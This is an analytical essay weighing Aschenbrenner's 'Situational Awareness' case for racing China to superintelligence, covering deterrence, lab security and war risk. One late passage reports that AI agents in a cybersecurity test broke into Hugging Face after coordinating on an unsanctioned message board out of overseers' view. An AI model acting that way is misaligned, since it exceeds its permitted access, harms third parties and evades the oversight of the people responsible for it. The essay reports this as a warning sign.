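# Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" and the dispute over racing China to superintelligence

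## What "Situational Awareness" argues

"Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead" is a series of essays, about 165 pages in total, that Leopold Aschenbrenner published online in June 2024. He forecasts that AI systems will surpass human beings by around 2030, and he argues that the United States must build them well ahead of China.

Aschenbrenner finished Columbia University at 19 and later joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he worked on a team that studied how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than humans. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. According to 胡 (2026), in *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金*, OpenAI said it dismissed him for improperly sharing internal information, while Aschenbrenner denied leaking and linked the dismissal to his criticism of the company's security. He published the series two months later. He wrote that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco,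 understood what was coming, and he wanted Washington to understand it too. The early chapters forecast how fast AI will improve. Later chapters cover the data centers it will need, the theft of AI secrets, the problem of controlling superhuman systems and the contest with China. The series ends by predicting that the government will step in.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aschenbrenner expects AGI to lead to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Model weights are the numbers an AI system learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the system. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer get more capability from the same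 computing power.

### The case for racing

Reduced to its steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence may arrive within the decade.
2. It will give whoever leads a decisive military advantage: a lead large enough to defeat a rival great power, including its nuclear forces, at little cost.
3. China can compete, by building power stations and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithmic secrets or model weights.
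4. A Chinese victory could make dictatorship permanent.
5. Only a "healthy lead" of about two years would let the United States slow down for safety and still stay ahead.
6. The United States must therefore lead, secure its laboratories and run a government project to build superintelligence. Once its victory is clear, it can offer China a deal.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a two-year lead in superintelligence would let a country disarm a nuclear power, because a state that came second could then lose its independence. If the lead only made a country richer and its army better, coming second would be harmful but survivable, and Americans could give up some of the lead in exchange for safety or an agreement.

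In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner forecasts superintelligence within the decade by extrapolating trends. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind the largest AI systems was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms added about as much again. Together, these trends increase effective computing power tenfold a year, or ten-thousandfold over four years. He adds gains from "unhobbling", which means removing the handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has, for instance by turning a chatbot into an agent that can complete a long task alone. In the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, language models went from about the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner argues that another jump of that size would bring AGI, and he calls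 its arrival by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Copies of the AGI would then take over AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

Much of what Aschenbrenner forecast for the middle of the decade has happened. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article in which Stephen Witt credits him with foreseeing that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defense budget, that Chinese spies would target AI companies, that traditional software firms would struggle, and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. This is a good record on technology and money, but it is not yet evidence of what a lead in AI would do in a war.

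### Could superintelligence defeat a nuclear power?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate a decisive advantage. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in, while the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. Its losses were 292 dead and 31 tanks, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks for Iraq. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and sensors and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

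He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could open a gap as wide as that one. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would work on weapons day and night and make a century of military progress in less than ten years. Robots would also take over factory work, and the economy might grow by tens of percent a year, so the leading country would have a larger arsenal as well as a better one. He thinks a lead of only months might suffice if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

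Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, and even an army that can rout its enemy in four days cannot safely invade a country able to destroy its cities. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this but claims that superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors and analysis could find mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines, locate the nuclear forces and sabotage them. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. As an early example, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of some 300 missiles and drones. But if those 300 had carried nuclear warheads, the one percent that got through could have destroyed three cities.

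In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon answers claims of this kind at length. He starts from Thomas Schelling's point in the 1960s that nuclear weapons changed world politics because a state can use them to destroy its enemy's cities without first beating its enemy's army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its warheads make it quite secure against invasion, and an American advantage of thousands of warheads has not persuaded it to stop building more. A country made rich by AI would face the same obstacle unless it could eliminate the other side's nuclear weapons in a first strike or defend against them almost perfectly.

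Fearon doubts that AI will provide either one. A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at about the same time, and thousands of pieces of hardware and software must work. If, for example, a thousand independent steps must all succeed and each has a 99.9 percent chance, the whole operation succeeds about 37 percent of the time. Planners can add backups, but they cannot rehearse the attack under real conditions, and Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent adviser could reliably estimate its odds.

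The defender can also respond by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks and moving its forces at random. It can station missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where an enemy navy can't reach them. A missile shield also encourages the defender to build weapons that go around it. Fearon notes that worry about American missile defense appears to have contributed to Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered torpedo built to travel long distances.

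Fearon concedes that the first country to exploit AGI on the battlefield might gain advantages short of conquest. It might seize marginal territory, or improve its odds in a first strike against a rival that did not respond. If the rival built more arms to restore its deterrent, that would carry its own dangers. Fearon's main worry is that individuals and small groups could use AI to make weapons of mass destruction.

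A defender of Aschenbrenner can reply, as Aschenbrenner himself says, that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence could do. His examples of sensors, drones and interceptors leave out any new science the machines might discover, much as a cavalry officer in 1900 would not have foreseen the intercontinental missile. Fearon calls this style of argument "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. For example, if an AI could break into a country's nuclear command system, the country could isolate the system from outside networks. But if the AI could then brainwash or extort the people who run it, Fearon admits that he does not know what anyone could do. He objects that once every power consistent with physics is allowed, the threats become infinite and no policy protects against them, so the possibility of such powers is not a reason to favor any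 particular policy.

That reply is fair, but it does not solve the problem of time. Fearon's countermeasures work only if the weaker state has them in place before the stronger one can strike, and he grants that delays could matter, at least in conventional war. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the attacker gains decades of technology within a year or two, which is less time than a navy takes to design a submarine. But the attacker would face delays too, because, as Fearon points out, even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to go through manufacturing, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Robots may shorten this process, but they have to be built first. Meanwhile, China could expand its decoys, isolated networks and dispersed launchers now, without superintelligence.

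The Gulf War comparison is therefore persuasive for a war against a country like Iraq but much less so for a war against China. A government with superintelligence might well be able to disarm a nuclear rival and still not dare to try, because it could lose its own cities if the untested plan failed. The rival's leaders may still fear such an attack and act on that fear, even if Fearon is right.

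### Whose dictatorship?

The fourth premise concerns power over a country's own citizens as much as power over other states. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, but soldiers can mutiny and crowds can take to the streets. Aschenbrenner imagines a ruler whose army and police are robots programmed for perfect obedience, and whose AI systems assess every citizen for dissent with the help of nearly perfect lie detectors. Unlike any past dictatorship, this one might last forever, and it could impose its will abroad too. Aschenbrenner writes that he wants a system that leaves room for experiment and for correcting mistakes because he does not know what the right values are, so his case does not depend on Western values being better.

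Obedient machines would also free an American president, or the head of an AI company, from depending on other people's consent. Fearon observes that if superintelligence really did confer godlike powers, racing for them would make little sense, because "no accountability mechanisms could be secure enough to trust even one's own government". He cites Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warned in 2025 that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects might seize power with an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person.

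Shahid Khan Naeem, in Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), argues that talk of an existential struggle with China gives Silicon Valley a convenient defense against efforts to rein in its power at home. Silicon Valley may benefit from this claim, but the claim could still be true.

Aschenbrenner puts his hope in the American constitutional tradition, and he would rather see superintelligence controlled by an elected government and its chain of command than by the head of a start-up. His comparison with China is strong, because courts, elections and a free press restrain an American president far more than anything restrains Xi Jinping. But in an emergency those restraints depend on people refusing to carry out orders, and the robot soldiers he describes would replace those people. His argument therefore gives Americans good reason to want China not to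 win, and equally good reason to settle who may command such machines, and who can overrule that person, before anyone builds them.

### The government project

The last step in Aschenbrenner's case for racing is a government AGI program, which he calls "The Project". He thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence or keep it from foreign spies, and he expects Washington to reach the same conclusion and have some form of the program running by 2027 or 2028. His model is the Manhattan Project. The government would not have to nationalize the laboratories outright, since they might work for it much as defense contractors do.

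In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. People in Silicon Valley had talked about such a project for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set one up and secure it, but the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's series. The Commission's endorsement shows that the argument had gained support in Washington within five months, though it doesn't establish that the argument is sound.

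Events since then have partly matched his predictions. In 2026, during a contract dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the AI system Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. But the leading laboratories remain private companies, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Aschenbrenner's dates for a government project have not yet passed. Washington has also supported AI development in the Gulf, which he warned against when he asked whether anyone would have done the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blogger's audit of his predictions, the Trump administration in November 2025 authorized the export of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to two Gulf companies, G42 and HUMAIN, and a data center complex with a planned capacity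 of five gigawatts was under construction in the Emirates. The decision to allow the exports suggests that the administration does not see AI chips as Aschenbrenner does.

### The 2026 letter

Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund named after the series. His latest forecast, in a letter to the fund's investors dated November 24, 2026, is for "full-on superintelligence in 2028", according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. The fund's model projects that 2027 will bring two to six years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, with a median of about three, according to 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. By November 2027, AI would fully automate about 95 percent of Anthropic's work on developing models, and superhuman automated researchers would follow by the end of that year.

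There is substantial evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research, as Aschenbrenner said it would. Anthropic's AI agents now work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works. The independent evaluator METR, using Anthropic's internal data, estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. But an intelligence explosion that fits ten years of progress into one needs a tenfold speedup, far more than METR's estimate. The letter contains one reason for caution, which 晓静 also reports: researchers can produce 50 times as much code while running only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips. Aschenbrenner thinks such limits will slow the acceleration without stopping it.

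He also stands to gain or lose a great deal of money on the forecast. Anthropic is the fund's largest private investment, worth about 14.8 times what the fund paid when the company went public. The fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter of 2026, after bets on AI stocks made with borrowed money went wrong, though Dina reports that it was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September. Varun notes that his wife is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive. His financial interest goes back to the beginning, as the notes to a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, already list his plan to start an AGI investment firm among the topics. These ties are a reason to give more weight to METR's estimate than to his extrapolation from it, but they don't make the forecast wrong, and investing on his own predictions shows that he believes them.

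The letter seems to add nothing on China. The forecasts that 晓静 describes cover research, revenue, chips, energy and the fate of large companies, but not a race with Beijing. 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives a source for each of Aschenbrenner's boldest claims. It attributes the government project and the claim that the free world must win to the 2024 series. The commentary also points out an inconsistency: Aschenbrenner once treated a government project as the inevitable outcome, yet he leaves it out of the timetable for his own investments. His largest private investment was a stake in a laboratory that such a project would absorb.

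## Whether the United States can keep a lead and use it for safety

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that the best Chinese AI models were, at most, equal to those of second-tier American laboratories. He expected American researchers to stay well ahead if they could keep their methods secret, but doubted they would.

### How China could catch up

Training the largest AI systems takes chips and electricity, and in Situational Awareness Aschenbrenner argued that electricity would be harder to get. He envisioned a trillion-dollar data center drawing 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade China had built about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American projects could spend ten years on permits and environmental review. He admitted that Chinese chips were worse, with Huawei's Ascend 910B costing two to three times as much as Nvidia's equivalent for the same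 performance. But he thought China could absorb the difference. Manufacturing accounts for less than 20 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center. On those figures, tripling the manufacturing cost would make the whole data center less than a quarter more expensive. He wrote that it was an open question how many chips China could make.

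Aschenbrenner thought China was most likely to stay competitive by stealing algorithmic secrets. He argued that American methods could soon give as much of an advantage as a data center 10 to 100 times larger, so stealing them would help China more than any loosening of chip export limits. Model weights would matter later, once AI systems can do AI research, because China could then steal the weights and use them to start its own intelligence explosion, even from far behind. He wrote that this scenario worried him most, partly because China might skip the precautions that slowed the Americans down.

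Some critics reply that stolen methods are useless without the hands-on know-how of the engineers who developed them. Aschenbrenner agrees that nobody can learn from a document how to keep a huge training run going, but he says Chinese engineers have already learned it by training large models themselves. He thinks they lack the recipe, such as the design of the model and the rules for scaling it up, and that an insider could pass that on in a one-hour call. Judging by the models they have built since, he was right about the engineers' skill. But engineers that good may also be able to work out the recipe without stealing it, and better security at labs in San Francisco would not prevent that.

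### Locking down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner's chapter *Lock Down the Labs* describes AI companies that claimed to be building the most powerful weapon in history but protected it no better than ordinary office software. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of the laboratories, rated itself at level 0 on a scale where level 3 would keep out North Korea and level 4 would give it some chance against the most capable states. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took AI files from the company by pasting them into Apple's Notes app and saving them as PDFs. By Aschenbrenner's account, Google caught him only because he made other mistakes, such as promptly launching start-ups in China.

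The first remedies Aschenbrenner proposes would take little effort. AI companies could copy the habits of trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. Perhaps a few dozen people at an AI company need the details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet those people and watch them closely.

Stopping an all-out Chinese effort to steal model weights would take much stricter security. Aschenbrenner wants data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, including the ones that run finished models. Researchers would hold security clearances, work in rooms built for classified material and give up some of their freedom to leave. Running any code would require several people's approval, and the National Security Agency would keep trying to break in to test the defenses. He thinks only the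 government can enforce these measures. One security expert told him that even after a crash program by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority. The work would have to start years before AGI because it requires new hardware and new data center designs.

Aschenbrenner accepts that tighter security would slow research. He argues that if it slows American laboratories by 10 percent, they still keep most of their advantage, whereas theft could eliminate it. The LessWrong post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security good enough to stop a state would slow research a lot, including safety research. If so, the slowdown would use up some of the lead time that security protects.

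Aschenbrenner's best historical case for secrecy comes from the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that can be used to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The next year Walther Bothe in Heidelberg got the same measurement wrong. The German project had no published figure to check his against, so it turned to heavy water and never recovered. Secrecy clearly helped, but it would have made no difference if Bothe had measured correctly.

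The laboratories have tightened security since 2024. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has recruited intelligence veterans to watch its own staff, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the superintelligence team works. These are roughly the measures a careful trading firm would take. In a talk, *Security*, a co-leader of an industry task force of about 40 people said it aims within three years to give American laboratories the option of "security level 5", the top of a scale from the research institute RAND. Aschenbrenner's 2024 series put superintelligence at about 2030, but his November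 2026 letter to investors moved the date up to 2028, which may be too soon for the task force to meet its aim.

### What has leaked

Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. No publicly known case amounts to such a leak. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips, but he took them before Aschenbrenner published. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, and Anthropic told investors that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs. Because a competent spy would leave no public trace, the lack of a known leak is only weak evidence that none took place.

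The best test of whether the United States can keep a lead is what Chinese laboratories can do. Aschenbrenner thought the next big advance would come from methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and that China would get stuck without American secrets. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did much the same, and published an account of how it worked, which made the method available to everyone. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek stole the method. China therefore got a key breakthrough on the schedule Aschenbrenner predicted, but apparently through its own research. That is worse for his strategy than a theft would have been, because security can't stop a rival from discovering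 the same method.

His chapter on security leaves out another way of copying a model, called distillation, in which a developer puts a vast number of questions to a competitor's model and trains its own model on the answers. OpenAI has accused Chinese companies of doing this, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of harvesting millions of exchanges with Claude. Guards and isolated data centers don't help against distillation, because the company sells the answers. The company can ban suspicious accounts or stop selling its best models to the public.

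### How far behind China is

The best Chinese models are now months behind the American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) compared the benchmark scores of models whose weights anyone can download with those of the best closed models on sale. He put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity, the skill with the most obvious military use.

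Both estimates probably understate the American lead, because they cover only public models and the leading American laboratories have stronger ones that they have not released. Distillation may also raise a model's benchmark scores more than its ability to do new research. Still, Aschenbrenner expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked, and the public record shows no such lead.

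China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy but too few chips. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. Aschenbrenner had expected power to be the main constraint rather than chips, at least for the 100-gigawatt data centers he was writing about, which nobody has come close to building. He estimated that effective computing power grows tenfold a year, so a fourteenfold gap amounts to a little over a year of progress. This gap is between two sites, and the national gap could be smaller or larger once China's many smaller sites are counted.

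The shortage also weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that the theft of model weights would erase the American lead. Automated researchers run on chips and need more chips for their experiments, so a government that stole such a system but had a fraction of the computing power could run only a fraction of the copies. It would gain a great deal, but the United States would keep some of its lead.

### Whether China is racing

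Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that the Chinese government will go all out for superintelligence once it "wakes up" to AGI. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke for The Wire China, finds little sign of this. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and the country's leaders had not made it a national goal. The leaders wanted AI in factories, hospitals and offices to help the economy move away from cheap exports. The essay concludes that the race to AGI was real but was between American companies.

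Ó hÉigeartaigh has gone further elsewhere, concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). One of his co-authors gives the details in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official decided that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead.

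China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for AI, does not mention AGI, and its latest Five-Year Plan mentions only exploring "development paths" toward it. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. The developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Beijing has even discouraged imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had agreed to let China buy. It would surely take the chips if it thought the next two years would decide its survival.

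On the other side, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that China has never played down its state-backed pursuit of AGI and is trying several routes at once, including AI modeled on the brain and AI that learns from the physical world through robots. Chinese companies have also become more ambitious. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 they were trying to catch up with Anthropic on AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That month the idea of an intelligence explosion also appeared in the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*,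 which warned that one could produce AI that threatens human survival but did not call for a slowdown.

On this evidence, Chinese companies are racing but the Chinese state is not. Aschenbrenner could accept that, because he wrote that the government had yet to wake up. He and his critics disagree about what would change that. He expects the government to respond to the technology itself, as AI takes over programming and its makers' revenues soar. Gideon Futerman, who published a critique of the series in 2024, expects it to respond to people like Aschenbrenner.

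Futerman relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis in which Nathan Sears examined how great powers dealt with threats to all of humanity, from the atomic bomb to the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that governments tended to fail when they treated the danger as a matter of national survival, because each then looked for an advantage over the others. Futerman counts 31 uses of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's series and six of "humanity". He argues that once officials believe the nation's survival depends on reaching superintelligence first, they will race whether or not anyone is racing them, and their rivals will notice. A small episode in Transformer's article supports his argument. In 2025 the White House published an AI plan whose first line announced a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that this made life very hard for people in China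 arguing for safeguards.

Futerman probably overstates the influence of one essay. Transformer traces American talk of an AI race to 2017, and Zhipu and Tencent have commercial reasons to want AI that improves itself. But his argument still works if Aschenbrenner didn't start the race and only made it harder to stop. If Beijing has not yet decided to compete for superintelligence, an American crash program is one of the things most likely to persuade it to.

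### Whether anyone can spend the lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead so that it can use some of that time for safety. With a two-year lead, the government could pause development for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or devote much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A two-month lead would be too short for either, and each side would rush toward systems far smarter than people for fear that the other would get there first.

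The measured gap of three to seven months is much closer to Aschenbrenner's bad case than to his good one. The six-month pause he gives as an example would take nearly all of that lead or exceed it. China's shortage of chips may stretch the real lead past a year, but nobody can be sure, and a government can use a lead for safety only if it believes it has one. Rendall and colleagues point out that officials can count missiles but not the abilities of an AI system, and the secrecy that Aschenbrenner recommends would make a rival's progress even harder to judge. Futerman cites the American fear of a "missile gap" during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was behind, and the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb program had failed.

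Racing could also use up the lead before anyone decides to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race leaves less time for alignment research, draws people and money away from it, and rewards developers who loosen their restraints. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one sets the pace. Rendall and colleagues most fear loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them and people can no longer stop them. In an early sign of trouble, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been using an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

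Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that they could either help or hurt the United States. That is plausible for testing and reporting rules, but it can't be true of a six-month halt, which is what Aschenbrenner wants the lead for.

A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival down. Better security and limits on chip exports do this without shortening the time left for safety research. *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, a detailed commentary on the series, takes roughly this view. It argues that pushing American laboratories to go faster is a mistake, and could only begin to make sense once they had fixed their security. Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the laboratories is therefore stronger than his case for racing, and someone can accept it while rejecting the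 race. However, a rival that is shut out may react badly, which bears on the risk of war.

Anthropic has tried using a little of its lead for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and it has paused the general release of such models until it has better filters against misuse.

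A six-week delay is half as long as a three-month lead, but it seems to reduce the lead by far less than half. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, the AI Futures Project (December 2026) modeled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic has shown that a leading company will slow down somewhat without waiting for a two-year lead over China, but not that anyone would accept a delay long enough to matter.

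The delay also binds only Anthropic, whose closest competitors are American. If Anthropic stops for six months, OpenAI or Google may overtake it long before a Chinese laboratory does, so Anthropic cannot use the national lead for safety on its own. Aschenbrenner's government project would solve this by putting the laboratories under one authority that could order them all to stop. But the officials giving that order would have built the project to beat China. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has promised global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

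## Whether the race invites a Chinese attack or a war over Taiwan

Aschenbrenner accepts that the race could start a war. He expects superintelligence to create "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because rivals will have only a short time before the leader's advantage becomes permanent. They will want to disable the leader's computing clusters before it can use superintelligence to build drone swarms or an impenetrable missile defense. He sees this as another reason to win by a wide margin, but his critics think a wide margin would provoke such an attack.

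In political science, a preventive attack is one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Many writers on AI call this preemption, but that word strictly means striking first when the rival is about to attack.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use Aschenbrenner's own premises to argue against his conclusion. They grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

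Superintelligence can give the United States a decisive advantage over China only by taking away China's ability to deter it with the threat of nuclear retaliation. China would therefore see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and would have to act before the project succeeded.

An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but Katzke and Futerman think China might gamble on a limited attack against data centers and chip plants, using hackers, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons. The attack would only have to erase the American lead, and China might hope that Washington would limit its response because it also wants to avoid nuclear war. They cite a war game in which players who fell behind in a race for transformative AI regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game is some evidence of how people behave once they accept its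 premises, but it doesn't show whether real leaders will accept them.

Katzke and Futerman find three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and argue that each undercuts the case for racing.

- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no rival to beat.
- The United States might hide how far it has got. But the power use, the construction, the supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
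- China might think it has a good chance of winning. But then the race must be very close, which leaves no time to spare for safety.

The argument that the United States could build its lead before China recognizes the importance of superintelligence is too hasty. Aschenbrenner thinks China has not recognized it yet, but he expects the progress of AI itself to change that, which means China would notice just as the lead began to matter.

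The third condition is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's strategy. Judging by public models, China is three to seven months behind the United States, which is close enough for it to believe it can catch up. The two-year lead he wants would give the United States time for safety work, but it would also end that hope, giving China its strongest reason to attack.

Secrecy creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spying works, the American lead shrinks. If it fails, China loses its easiest way of keeping up, and an attack becomes more attractive. Extreme security would probably also concentrate the project in a few guarded sites, which one attack could destroy. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who wanted rivals to be able to restrain American racing might oppose "security level 5", the standard an American industry task force is working toward. With weaker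 security, rivals could see more of what the laboratories were doing, and could sabotage them with hackers instead of missiles. But it would also let in North Korea and anyone else who wanted the model weights, so the dilemma is a poor argument for weak security.

The three conditions leave out the possibility that China understands superintelligence and expects to lose the race, but still does not attack because it thinks attacking would be worse than losing.

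### Why China might hold back

Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but see reasons to doubt that this would happen here. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over something that looks as harmless as a rival's computer research. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than let the Soviet Union gain an advantage.

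How far the threat of nuclear retaliation deters China from attacking depends on what it expects to happen if it does nothing. To use invented numbers, suppose its leaders believe that an American victory would bring a 60 percent chance of losing their independence, and that a strike would cut this to 20 percent. Suppose also that they consider nuclear war equally bad. Striking then looks better than waiting if they think it carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, but worse if they think the risk is 50 percent. Aschenbrenner's premises therefore give China a reason to consider an attack, but they don't by themselves make one rational. Beijing would also need to believe that a strike would work and that the war would stay limited.

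Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a strike would work. Each country has hundreds of sites that matter to AI, and he argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither side could hit all of the other's without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure that a strike would fail, because the computing power for the largest systems is concentrated in a few places and is fairly easy to sabotage. The two are partly describing different goals. Destroying the American AI industry would take a war, while delaying one company's training run might only require cutting a few cables. But a short delay would gain China little if several American companies were close to the same result, and it would give Washington a grievance.

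Attacks that risk little are still hard to rule out. Karl Mueller, another RAND political scientist, points out in Kreps and colleagues that defenses deter an attacker only if it has something to lose by attacking. An invader always has a lot to lose, but a cyberattack may be worth trying even when it will probably fail, especially if nobody can prove who did it. A defender also has to protect chip plants, power lines, software and researchers, while the attacker can pick whichever is weakest.

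China would also have to decide when to strike. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from a thousand small steps and to reach some fields long before others, so Beijing would see no single event that meant it must act now or lose. Intelligence on the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Delaney replies that a government can deter without a clear red line. Russia does not know exactly what its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, and the uncertainty makes it more careful. That is a good answer about threats, but an attack is harder to leave vague because a leader has to decide when to order it. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. An explosion as fast as Aschenbrenner predicts would be easier to recognize than the gradual progress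 Mazarr expects, though it would leave less time to respond.

The race may not provoke an attack if leaders don't believe in superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect many of them to dismiss it as science fiction. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans develop it first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on Chinese official thinking, the country's experts see the competition as gradual and do not see a moment of defeat approaching.

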